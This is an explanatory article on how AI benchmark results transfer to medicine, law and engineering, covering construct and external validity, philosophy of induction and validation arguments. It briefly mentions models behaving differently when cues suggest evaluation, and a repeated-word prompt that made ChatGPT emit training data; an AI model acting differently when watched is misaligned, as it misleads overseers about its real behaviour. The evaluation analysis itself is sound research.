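# Transfer of AI safety and capability evidence between sectors such as medicine, law and engineering

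## What does it mean for AI evidence to transfer between sectors?

Developers, buyers and regulators judge what an artificial intelligence system can do, and how safe it is, largely by its scores on tests made up of questions or tasks. These tests cover a small part of the work that people want to give such systems, so readers often apply a score to some other kind of work. Using evidence from one setting to support a claim about another is called transfer. It matters most in fields such as medicine, law and engineering, where mistakes have serious consequences. Requirements and methods of evaluation vary a good deal from field to field, according to *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

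Suppose a hospital, a law firm and an engineering office are considering the same AI model. The vendor shows each of them a single score, 90 per cent on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, which is two points above the nearest rival. The hospital wants help with discharge letters, which a doctor will sign. The law firm wants to find earlier judgments relevant to a client's case, and the engineering office wants to check load calculations for small bridges. Zhu (2026) observes in *One Capability or Many?* that leaderboard rankings inform what real organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) also expects evaluation results to inform procurement, but warns that automated benchmarks cannot meet every purpose of evaluation.

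### The terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models or systems. The source setting is the tasks, users and conditions in which the evidence was gathered. For the vendor's figure, that might be 500 exam-style questions in English, each put to the model once, with nobody checking the answers. The target setting is the tasks, users and conditions that the claim is about. For the hospital, for example, it includes its own patients and doctors, and records with gaps in them. The three buyers share a source setting but have different target settings.

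The hospital and the law firm also differ in what they are buying. A model is the trained network. A system is the product that someone builds on it with prompts, tools and data; the law firm's system would probably add a search engine over a database of judgments. A workflow is the system together with the people who use and check it. The vendor's score is for the model, but the hospital will depend on a workflow in which a tired doctor may catch an error or approve it. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) makes a similar distinction for tools that help developers build AI responsibly. An efficacy evaluation tests whether a tool can work, and an effectiveness evaluation tests whether it makes a difference when people use it. Good efficacy results don't show that a tool is effective.

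A capability claim is a claim that a model, system or workflow can do a kind of task at a stated level. A safety claim is a claim that it keeps a stated harm below a stated level. The law firm makes a capability claim if it concludes that its system will find the leading judgment in nine searches out of ten. The hospital makes a safety claim if it concludes that fewer than one letter in ten thousand will contain a dangerous dosing error. The engineering office may want to claim both that the system finds most arithmetical slips and that it almost never passes a calculation with a missing load. Each buyer would be basing a different claim on the same test score of 90 per cent. One wrong answer in ten on the test does not support the hospital's figure of one in ten thousand, but it does not refute it either, because the questions were not discharge letters and no doctor read the answers.

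### Construct validity and external validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, tasks, places or times. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates the two this way in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). But Raji, Bender and colleagues treat construct validity as an issue of external validity in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), an early and much-cited critique. The separation is still useful, because a test can measure exactly what its makers say it measures and have little bearing on a buyer's work.

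BBQ, a benchmark of social bias in language models, has doubtful construct validity. In one item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage does not settle it. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this concern by comparing how 53 models ranked on BBQ accuracy with how they ranked on other benchmarks. On average, the BBQ ranking correlated more strongly with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). A buyer who takes high BBQ accuracy as evidence of fairness may therefore be looking at evidence of reasoning. This mistake is easy to make because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that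 companies report when they release a model.

A 2023 coding test illustrates a failure of external validity. Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming competitions. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none posted later, so the result on older problems did not hold for newer ones of the same kind. The model had probably memorised the older problems with their answers. If so, the test also had a problem with construct validity, because it measured recall when its users thought it measured programming.

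External validity can fail even between similar settings. New machine-learning methods often perform worse than expected on datasets similar to the ones in the papers that introduced them, according to *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation*. A model may also behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being evaluated. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this as a threat to external validity because the cue will probably be absent in ordinary use.

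"Valid" is therefore a poor permanent label for a benchmark. *ECBD* (2024), a framework for designing language benchmarks around evidence, ties validity to the intended use of the results. The vendor's test might be a sound basis for tracking a model family from year to year but not for the hospital's decision. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that even when a claim about what a model can do is well supported, applying the benchmark result in practice needs its own justification.

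### Four kinds of claim

How much evidence a buyer needs depends on the claim, and four kinds come up again and again.

The law firm may only want to know which of two models is better. The ranking can hold in a new setting even if the scores don't, since any change that lowers both scores by a similar amount leaves the order intact. However, on 500 independent questions, an accuracy of 90 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 500). If the two models' errors are unrelated, the vendor's two-point lead is about one standard error of the difference, which chance could easily produce. Rankings can also depend on how the models are prompted. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier large benchmark study, and found an average correlation of 0.74 on ten shared benchmarks and 0.25 on four others, where HELM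 had put worked examples into the prompt and they had not. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets. Even if the firm correctly identifies the better model, that model may still be too poor for its work.

The hospital needs to know how often the system fails, so the score's numerical value must be approximately right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the standard conditions for reading a benchmark score as an expected error rate: the model must be independent of the test data, the test items must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Even ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to test image recognition, meets these conditions only in part. It has plenty of images, but researchers kept adapting their models to earlier results on the same data. When all the conditions hold, the score can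 be used to estimate the failure rate on more items like those in the test. Estimates for other kinds of data, tasks or measures of error require further conditions.

Whether a score transfers also depends on how the test counts success. Suppose a model solves a task on 30 per cent of attempts. If the tester allows ten independent attempts and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the reported score is 97 per cent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). That score might be useful to an engineer who can automatically identify the correct attempt, but a hospital that sends out the first draft should expect a success rate of 30 per cent.

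A different claim is that a particular failure can or cannot occur at all. For example, the engineering office might ask whether the system would ever approve a bridge calculation that leaves out the weight of snow. A single observed case is enough to show that a failure can occur. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever made it output several megabytes of its training data, a weakness that had gone unnoticed even though millions of people were using the model. Trials without a failure cannot prove that the failure is impossible, but they do limit how frequent it can be. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, 300 independent trials would all be free of failures about 5 per cent of the time. A run of 300 such trials is therefore fair evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, but it does not show that the rate is zero. That limit applies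 only to cases like the ones in the trials. An observed failure transfers more readily than an absence of failures, but the office must still find out whether anything in its own work could trigger it.

Whether a model can do something is a separate question from how often it does so, for abilities as well as for failures. Phuong and colleagues repeated their tests of advanced models many times and found that the best scores came from answers the models rarely produced, so the models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to on a given try. Someone worried about misuse would want to know whether a model can solve a task at all, while someone buying a reliable assistant would want to know how often it does. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accordingly suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess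 risk.

Finally, all three buyers have to decide whether use is acceptable. That depends on how severe the failures are, how likely someone is to catch them, how well the buyer's current method performs, and who bears the harm, none of which is in the score. Missing a judgment in one search out of fifty may be tolerable if a junior lawyer always runs a second search, but missing loads at the same rate would not be if the office had planned to drop its human check. Two organisations with identical evidence can also need different systems. One company that uses AI to screen job applicants may prefer to miss no strong candidate, while another may prefer to let few weak ones through, and the better system for the first can be the worse one for the second.

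### How well benchmarks document what they measure

A buyer making any of these inferences needs to know what the test measured and how its makers chose the tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark papers provide this information. The review began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

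Of these papers, 53.4 per cent presented any evidence of construct validity, and a paper could count even if its authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others cannot tell whether a lead such as the vendor's two points is just noise.

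The choice of tasks is more worrying for transfer. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter relied at least partly on data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on AIME questions would not predict success with larger numbers. Engineers routinely work with less convenient numbers, though their system, unlike the bare model, may include a calculator. The nearest thing to evidence of external validity in the review is that 31.2 per cent of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, similarly notes that many studies claim a model will work in the real world without reporting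 whether their sample matches the population there.

These percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and where two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement was moderate (a chance-corrected score of 0.524, where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review and those in specialist journals, which may well include some of the tests closest to medicine or law. A benchmark may also be valid even if nobody has published evidence that it is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless", but Bean and colleagues are milder in their own worked example. They judge GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, with three reservations. Models have probably seen some of the problems in training, which inflates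 later scores. Its makers did not analyse the errors that models make, and a score on it is less clear evidence of how well a model reasons logically in general.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with faults in benchmarking. It sorts the faults into nine areas, including poor documentation of data, weak construct validity, commercial pressure and the gaming of results. In one example, a radiology model appeared to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy, but it had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by over 20 per cent when the images that showed drains were left out. The high score was therefore poor evidence that the model could help a hospital find untreated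 patients.

Eriksson and colleagues found papers by following citations from one critical paper to the next, and they left out most papers that propose new benchmarks. Their collection therefore shows what can go wrong with benchmarks, but not how often. They conclude that benchmarks are currently unfit to be the only or main source of the safety and capability assurances that policy makers want, and this conclusion does not depend on how often the problems occur.

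Both reviews rest on what researchers have written about benchmarks, whereas Desai and colleagues analysed the scores themselves, from 56 benchmarks, 48 of them in the main comparison. Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models quite differently. Benchmarks with different capability labels, such as "knowledge" and "reasoning", ranked them so similarly that the labels hardly marked a distinction, perhaps because a single statistical dimension, called a general factor, accounts for much of the variation in models' scores. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared answer and grading format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement among safety tests may reflect the many-sided nature of safety rather than bad test design. Either way, a good result on one test of "bias" gives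 a buyer weak grounds for expecting a good result on another, even before the model is used outside the laboratory.

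## Must a claim be justified in each field's own terms?

A hospital, a law firm and an engineering office can each ask a vendor why a score of 90 per cent on a general test should count in favour of using the model for their work. To settle such questions, doctors look to clinical trials, lawyers to statutes and earlier judgments, and engineers to load tests and design codes. Philosophers disagreed about what these differences imply long before AI language models existed. Some conclude that evidence must meet the standards of the field in which people will rely on it. Others reply that the rules of good reasoning are the same everywhere, and that a field only supplies the facts.

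### Toulmin's fields of argument

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin made the best-known case for separate standards in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his example, a speaker claims that Harry is a British subject. When a challenger asks "What have you got to go on?", the speaker offers data, in this case that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger may accept this and still ask "How do you get there?" More facts about Harry won't help, because the same question arises for each of them. The speaker needs a warrant, a general statement that entitles people to take this kind of step, such as that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Some warrants entitle the speaker to say "necessarily", and others only "probably" or "presumably". The grounds for accepting a warrant are called its backing, and in Harry's case they are the nationality laws.

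The vendor's data is the test score, and its claim is that the model will probably cope with the law firm's research. The warrant would have to be something like "a model that scores 90 per cent on this test can usually do legal research". The firm can accept the score and still ask what backs the warrant.

Toulmin also separates the force of a word from the criteria for using it, as *On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic* (2002) explains. The force of a word such as "cannot", "must" or "probably" is what it implies in practice, which is the same in every field. The criteria are the grounds that justify using the word, and these vary between fields. An engineer who says that a beam cannot carry a load and a lawyer who says that a court cannot hear an appeal are both telling the listener to rule something out. But the engineer justifies "cannot" by the strength of the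 steel, and the lawyer by the statute that limits the court's powers.

Toulmin argues that data, warrants and backing all depend on the field, and that little apart from the layout of an argument stays constant. He concludes that "we must judge each field of substantial arguments by its own relevant standards". If he is right, a developer who tells a hospital and an engineering firm that a system is "probably safe" gives both the same advice but must justify it to each on different grounds. The hospital would want to know what happened to patients, and the engineers would want to know how large a margin remains before a structure fails, so evidence that satisfied a software company might not satisfy either of them.

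### Norton's material theory of induction

*A Material Theory of Induction*, by the philosopher John Norton (2003), reaches a similar conclusion from examples in chemistry. Norton compares two inductions, or inferences from observed cases to unobserved ones, that have the same wording. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Chemists rely on inferences like the first so much that textbooks give an element's melting point after only a few measurements. The second inference is weak because "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which may melt at different temperatures.

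Both inferences follow the template "some As are Bs, therefore all As are Bs", so the template cannot explain why only one of them is good. Requiring the As to be uniform leaves open which differences matter, since samples of bismuth differ in shape and location without weakening the inference. Norton argues that nobody can say which differences do matter without using facts about bismuth and wax. Without such facts, "uniform" just means "such that the template works". The chemist is entitled to generalise because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, though there are exceptions such as sulphur, which comes in several forms with different melting points. Norton's slogan for his view is "All induction is local", because facts of this kind hold only in particular domains.

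*What Powers Inductive Inference?*, a chapter of Norton's later book on the theory, distinguishes two ways for an induction to fail. A long run of snowy winters is a good reason to expect snow next winter if the climate is stable, and anyone who then sees none has been unlucky. If the climate is warming, the same run was never a good reason. Similarly, when a hospital finds an error in a discharge letter, it may be one of the errors the hospital expected from the test score, or the score may never have applied to discharge letters. A larger test of the same kind would give a more precise score but would not show which explanation is right.

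Some inferences about AI resemble the one about bismuth. Two copies of a trained network that run with the same settings carry out the same computation, so a test of one copy is good evidence about the other. "Legal work" is more like wax, because it includes summarising contracts, finding judgments and advising a client whether to settle. A buyer would need to know some further fact about AI models before inferring success at one of these tasks from success at another.

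### Goodman's riddle

Norton connects the melting points with a riddle that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet the two statements predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date. Something other than fit must explain why everyone expects green. Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that it has a record of successful use in earlier predictions, which "grue" lacks.

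*When benchmark inferences do not compose* applies the riddle to AI. Suppose a model does well on a benchmark in which every question comes with the relevant legal text. The results fit the description "good at legal reasoning", but also "good at legal questions when someone supplies the text" and "good at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources". All three descriptions imply the same results on the test but different results in the law firm's job, where the system has to find the current law, compare sources and write a memo with citations. Another thousand questions written to the same rules might not show which description is right.

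Entrenchment is a poor guide in this case. "Good at legal reasoning" is the most familiar of these descriptions, but its track record comes from predictions about people. The correct description may look as contrived as "grue". For example, the description that fitted GPT-4's Codeforces results was "good at easy problems posted before 5 September 2021".

### Rules and abilities that fields share

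A generalist can accept the riddle and still deny that each field needs its own rules of evidence. The formula for a score's standard error is the same whether the questions concern drug doses or bridges. Probability theory also offers a way to choose between rival descriptions. Suppose the law firm has two hypotheses. On the first, the model is good at legal reasoning and will answer 90 per cent of questions correctly with or without the text. On the second, it depends on the text and will get 90 per cent right with it but only 40 per cent without it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

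odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the result on the first hypothesis divided by its probability on the second.

If every question comes with its text, any result is equally probable under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds don't change even after 5,000 questions. Suppose the firm instead asks ten questions without the text and the model gets nine right. The ratio is then (0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.4⁹ × 0.6), or about 246 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis. This calculation isn't specific to law, and the firm can use it to decide which questions are worth asking.

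In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton admires probabilistic methods but denies that they apply everywhere by default. Anyone who uses them in a new domain must show that the facts there support them, for example that samples are drawn randomly from a population. In the law firm's calculation, somebody had to supply the 90 and 40 per cent and the odds before the test, and check that the ten questions were independent and typical of the firm's questions. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton stresses that a Bayesian calculation always needs such starting probabilities from outside, and that they strongly affect the answer. The firm can use the same formula as a hospital, but it needs evidence about models and legal questions to fill it in. Similarly, once the firm has written down its warrant, in Toulmin's sense, as a premise, logic alone settles whether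 the conclusion follows, but not whether the warrant is true.

The generalist also argues that if one ability causes success at many tasks, evidence of that ability in one field is also evidence about others. For example, a careful reader will probably notice a misplaced "not" in both a contract and a drug warning. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) want to identify such abilities in medical AI systems and use them to predict performance on untested tasks. Correlations between models' test scores are evidence about whether such abilities exist.

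Philosophers of education had a similar dispute in the 1980s about whether critical thinking is a general skill. Robert Ennis thought that it involves general abilities and dispositions, which schools could teach separately from existing subjects. Generalists like him accepted that disciplines apply arguments differently and use different language for them. McPeck (1981) criticised Ennis's work, arguing that thinking is always about something and that what counts as good thinking varies with the subject, so "critical thinking" does not name any single skill. He thought that uncritical students mostly lack a good education in the traditional sense, which a separate course in critical thinking would not give them.

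McPeck's premise is true, but his conclusion does not follow from it. Lifting is always lifting something, yet a strong back helps with both furniture and sacks of cement. To find out whether reasoning is similar, researchers would have to teach people to spot a kind of bad argument in one subject and test whether they also spot it in another. Ennis saw a need for more research. Okshevsky, reviewing papers on the question, credits Ennis with a comprehensive account of what each position implies for teaching and testing. Davies considers the choice between the two sides a false one. The ability to notice that two documents contradict each other may well carry over from patient records to contracts, for a person or a model, but knowing that a certain dose is dangerous for a child helps little with reading a contract.

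### Where one field ends and another begins

Anyone who wants separate proof for each field has to say what a field is. Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* gives two answers, according to *On Toulmin's Fields And Wittgenstein's Later Views On Logic*. In the first essay, two arguments belong to the same field when their data and conclusions are of the same "logical type". In the fourth, fields differ because they deal with different sorts of problem. His later books connect fields with disciplines or with the places where people argue, such as courts. *Toulmin's Logical Types* adds that he never clearly defined a logical type either. By the early 1980s, one critic was joking that the idea of a field could be made to mean almost anything.

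The definition of a field matters to someone buying an AI system. Checking the arithmetic in a drug dose and checking it in a load calculation may be the same sort of problem, but they belong to different disciplines. An engineering office could therefore use a hospital's evidence if fields are defined by type of problem, but not if they are defined by discipline. Medicine itself might be one field or dozens. Martínez García defends Toulmin by arguing that he meant "field" as a critical notion, to draw attention to standards that vary from field to field, and not as a working tool for analysing arguments. This is a fair defence of the book, but it doesn't help a regulator decide how many separate proofs to demand.

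Separate standards also risk relativism, which Godden thinks is best avoided. If each field is the only judge of its own standards, outsiders have no basis for criticising a trade that accepts a vendor's demonstration as proof of safety.

Norton's theory avoids most of the trouble over boundaries, because the domain of an inference is wherever the fact that supports it holds, which need not match a profession. The fact about elements covers the whole periodic table, and Norton describes the evidence for a mature science as a dense network that commonly extends beyond that science. For example, the discovery of a mineral that is not made of known elements would upset chemistry and then the quantum theory that underlies it.

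Even if "all induction is local", a result from one sector can support a claim in another, provided that whoever applies it there names the fact that connects the two settings and has grounds for believing that it holds in both. Suppose the hospital's system misreads tables in scanned records because of a fault in the software that turns images into text. If the law firm's system uses the same software, the fault will probably affect its scanned exhibits too. Yet even within one hospital, results from adults' discharge letters may not hold for children's, where doses depend on weight.

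This requirement is hard to meet because the connecting fact needs evidence, which depends on further facts that need evidence too. Norton allows researchers to adopt a fact provisionally, as long as they go on to find support for it. That is reasonable in a science where a wrong guess wastes some time, but a hospital that provisionally assumes its letters are similar enough to the test questions risks harming its patients if it is wrong.

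Generalists also have to check each case, because "the same ability lies behind both tasks" is an empirical claim that may be true of one pair of tasks and false of another. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* restates Norton's requirement in terms that a statistician would accept in any field: there must be reason to believe that the sample represents the target population within a reasonably narrow margin of error. The law firm would need some reason to think that 500 exam-style questions represent the searches its lawyers will run. It could look for that reason by auditing the argument link by link, as *When benchmark inferences do not compose* proposes.

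### The licensing examination

A common argument for trusting test scores compares AI systems to human professionals. If passing a licensing examination helps to qualify a medical graduate to treat patients, the argument goes, an AI system with a higher mark should be accepted too. Sun and colleagues imagine a medical practice that has shortlisted a junior doctor, Dr Alex Ivy, or "Dr A.I.", for excellent results in the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and ask how the practice should judge whether this candidate is ready. Even for people, a written examination may not be enough. The United Kingdom's Medical Licensing Assessment combines multiple-choice questions with a practical assessment, in which candidates respond to situations that could occur in medical practice.

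A pass in a medical exam supports trust in a graduate because the graduate has usually also spent years in training, much of it around patients, and will begin work under senior doctors. People who can pass also tend to have many abilities that the examiners never test. Toulmin (2003) remarks in *Fields of Argument and Modals* that people trust some speakers for their reputation alone, confident that a sound case lies behind whatever they seriously assert. Patients trust a licensed doctor in a similar way. This trust has limits, since a new doctor does not run a ward and nobody takes a medical licence as evidence that its holder can practise law.

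Some invented figures show how much candidates' backgrounds affect what a pass implies. Suppose that 90 per cent of medical graduates are competent before they sit the examination, and that 95 per cent of the competent ones and 20 per cent of the others pass. About 98 per cent of those who pass are then competent. Suppose that a second group has had no medical training beyond practice papers, and that only half of them are competent. The competent ones again pass 95 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of the others also pass because they are good at examinations. Only about 54 per cent of those who pass in this group are competent. Both groups have a pass rate of 87.5 per cent, so the examiners could not use their results to distinguish them. The records of human graduates cannot supply the share of AI systems that are competent before the examination, or the chance that an incompetent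 one passes.

The first thing to check is training, because the model may have memorised the examination questions, a risk that Sun and colleagues also raise. Fresh questions reduce that risk but do not show how the model would deal with a real patient, so Sun and colleagues also recommend practical assessments. Google's AMIE, an experimental system for medical conversations, has taken one in which actors played patients and specialists rated its performance. Memorised answers help less in such a test because it has no standard answers.

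The untested abilities are harder to replace. A graduate who can answer a difficult question about heart drugs can almost certainly notice that a page of the notes belongs to another patient, and will usually know when to ask for help, so examiners rarely need to check for these abilities in people. In a 2023 study that Sun and colleagues cite, GPT-4 passed the Japanese medical licensing examinations, but language models sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. Newer models may well do better, but a total mark would still hide such errors. Sun and colleagues add that concepts developed to describe human abilities may not fully fit AI systems. The hospital would therefore have to test separately for abilities that it takes for granted in a doctor. It would struggle to list them all, because examiners have never needed such a list.

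Supervision seems easier to provide, since a doctor can read every letter before it goes out, but senior doctors know less about the mistakes a new system makes than about those juniors tend to make. One model could also write all of a hospital's letters and repeat the same mistake throughout, whereas a junior doctor writes only some of them. Sun and colleagues expect supervision to become more selective as the technology improves. The hospital would accept an output when the evaluation predicts success, reject it when the evaluation predicts failure, and have a person check the borderline cases. It would need to test those predictions on its own letters, because a confident but wrong prediction of success would send out a letter that no doctor had read.

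In some respects an AI system is easier to examine than a graduate. A developer can test it in ten thousand simulated consultations before a hospital uses it with patients, and the results for one copy apply to other copies with the same prompts, tools and settings. But when the vendor replaces the model, the hospital needs some reason to believe that the old results still apply.

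## How is a result carried from one setting to another?

Schools and universities have long had the same problem as the hospital. They have to judge what someone can do elsewhere from their answers to a few dozen questions. Researchers in educational testing responded by writing out the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision, so that they could check each step. The same method works for AI systems, but an AI buyer often has to combine several studies that were not designed to be combined, so the reasoning that links one study to another also needs checking.

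### Kane's argument from score to decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, holds that people validate an interpretation of test scores, not the test itself. An interpretation is an argument from a score to a statement or decision, and it is valid to the extent that the argument is plausible. Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to place new students in calculus or remedial algebra. The college assumes that students need algebra to succeed in calculus, that the test measures the algebra they need, and that the pass mark separates those who are ready from those who are not.

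The college would probably list those assumptions if someone asked. It might overlook others, such as that the remedial course teaches the missing algebra, and that students who pass the test would gain little from the course. If the course taught nothing, placing students in it would be pointless even if the test measured algebra perfectly. Kane finds such hidden assumptions especially troublesome because they are usually harder to detect and fix than errors of logic.

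Kane therefore separates two arguments. The interpretive argument sets out the steps from score to decision, and the validity argument gives the evidence for those steps, concentrating on the most doubtful. He warns that without such a plan, researchers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get, which may not show whether the scores support the decision.

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), a guide for people who assess health professionals, describes four steps in Kane's later version of the argument: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. For the hospital with the vendor's score of 90 per cent, scoring turns the model's answers into marks, and it fails if the marking program rejects correct answers. Generalisation goes from the 500 questions to other questions of the same kind, extrapolation goes from examination questions to discharge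 letters, and decision goes from the quality of the letters to the choice to use the system.

The decision can also be wrong when every earlier step is right. Cook and Hatala cite the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Screening with it is no longer widely recommended, because levels are often high in men without cancer and because treating the cancers it finds often does not help. Doctors still use it to follow patients after treatment. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that "validity" has come to cover both what a score means and what people may use it for, which he considers incompatible. The blood test partly supports him, since the same measurement suits one use and not another. A buyer of an AI system has to settle both what a score means and whether it suits the intended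 use.

*The interpretation-use argument* reports a more practical complaint, that Kane's approach is too flexible to be workable. The usual advice, as in *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, is to look first at the most questionable assumptions. That helps someone designing a new study, but a buyer mostly has old ones. According to Cook and Hatala, evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, context and group it was collected for. In practice, people reuse it after judging how much the differences matter, which requires knowing what the differences are. They should demand more evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm.

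### Describing both settings

In *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (July 2026), Brett Reynolds proposed a way to list them. He calls it a projectibility audit, after the term Goodman used in his riddle about green and "grue" emeralds. A pattern is projectible if people are entitled to extend it from the cases they have seen to particular cases they have not. The auditor breaks an argument into steps and describes the settings at the start and end of each step under five headings. For the law firm that wants to rely on a vendor's test, the descriptions might look like this.

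| | Vendor's test | Law firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The bare model, in a named version | The model with a search tool, a drafting template and a reviewing lawyer |
| Population | New questions written from the same templates | Research requests that meet the firm's written rule |
| Conditions | A fixed prompt, with the legal texts supplied | The firm's own database and review instructions |
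| Outcome | Share of answers that are correct | Share of final memos with a serious defect |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

People could call both columns "legal tasks", although nothing in them matches. Wherever the two settings differ, the argument needs bridging evidence, meaning observations that show the result from the source setting also holds in the target setting. For example, to apply a result about drafts to reviewed memos, somebody has to score the same drafts before and after review. Applying a result about this year's version of the system to next year's requires testing the later version or showing that the changes don't matter.

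Some mismatches are easy to miss. A product may keep its name after the developer replaces the model inside it. Accuracy and defect rates both run from 0 to 1, but a 0.10 rise in test accuracy does not necessarily lower the rate of defective memos by 0.10. The population heading requires a rule for which cases count, because "employment cases" may mean routine files to the people who ran one study and urgent or disputed files to the readers of another.

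### Sound results that do not join

The main principle behind the audit is that two inferences can each be warranted when the chain combining them is not. Reynolds illustrates this with two hypothetical findings. In the first, a model answers 90 per cent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In the second, lawyers who follow a written procedure catch 99 per cent of the fabricated citations in a system's drafts. Together, these findings do not establish that the reviewed drafts will nearly always be sound.

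Suppose, however, that in 20 per cent of requests the system fails to find a controlling authority, such as an earlier judgment that the court must follow. The citations in the draft are all genuine, so checking them does not reveal the omission, and the procedure does not require the lawyers to run their own search. One final memo in five is then seriously defective, although both findings are still true. Neither study could detect this failure, because the test supplied the texts and the review study counted only fabricated citations. An auditor who compared the two descriptions of the outcome could spot the problem without knowing much law. Vendors of real legal research tools made a similar mistake when they advertised their products as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. Later measurements contradicted that claim.

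A chain can also fail when all five descriptions match. Suppose that one study relates systems' benchmark scores to the defects in their drafts, and that another measures how well lawyers remove defects from drafts by the same systems on the same requests. To predict the final memos from the benchmark score, the firm needs this formula:

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

B is the system's benchmark score. D is the state of the draft, and d stands for each state it can be in, here "defective" or "sound". Z is the event that the final memo is defective after review. P(Z | B) is the probability of Z given B, and Σ means the sum over every value of d. All the probabilities must refer to the same population of systems and requests. To calculate P(Z | B), the firm takes each state of the draft and multiplies its probability at a given score by the probability that a draft in that state,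 from a system with that score, becomes a defective memo. It then adds the products.

The first study gives P(D = d | B). The second gives only P(Z | D = d), the chance that a defect survives review, averaged over all the systems. The firm can safely use this average in the formula if the benchmark score adds no information about whether the review succeeds once the state of the draft is known, a condition called conditional independence. Reynolds says this might fail if high-scoring systems mostly omit an authority, which no citation reveals, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which any reviewer catches.

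The following figures, also invented, show how much damage this could do. Each group of systems drafts 1,000 memos, and review never makes a sound draft unsound.

| | High-scoring systems | Low-scoring systems |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 100 | 400 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 60 | 390 |
| Defective final memos | 40 (4%) | 10 (1%) |
| Prediction from the average catch rate | 10 (1%) | 40 (4%) |

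Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defects, or 90 per cent. A firm that applies this average to both groups of systems expects 1 per cent of the high-scoring systems' final memos to be defective and 4 per cent of the others'. The actual rates are 4 per cent for the high-scoring systems and 1 per cent for the others, so the firm would buy the worse product. The correct calculation for the high-scoring systems uses the share of their own defects that survive review, which is 0.4: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = 0.04. The kind of system is an effect modifier in this example, because it changes the size of the effect being measured, the effect of review.

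A result's uncertainty has to carry over as well. If a firm has seen only ten defects from high-scoring systems and its reviewers caught six, the 60 per cent catch rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and any prediction about final memos must include that uncertainty. Studies that share questions, a scoring program or closely related models also provide less support than the same number of independent studies.

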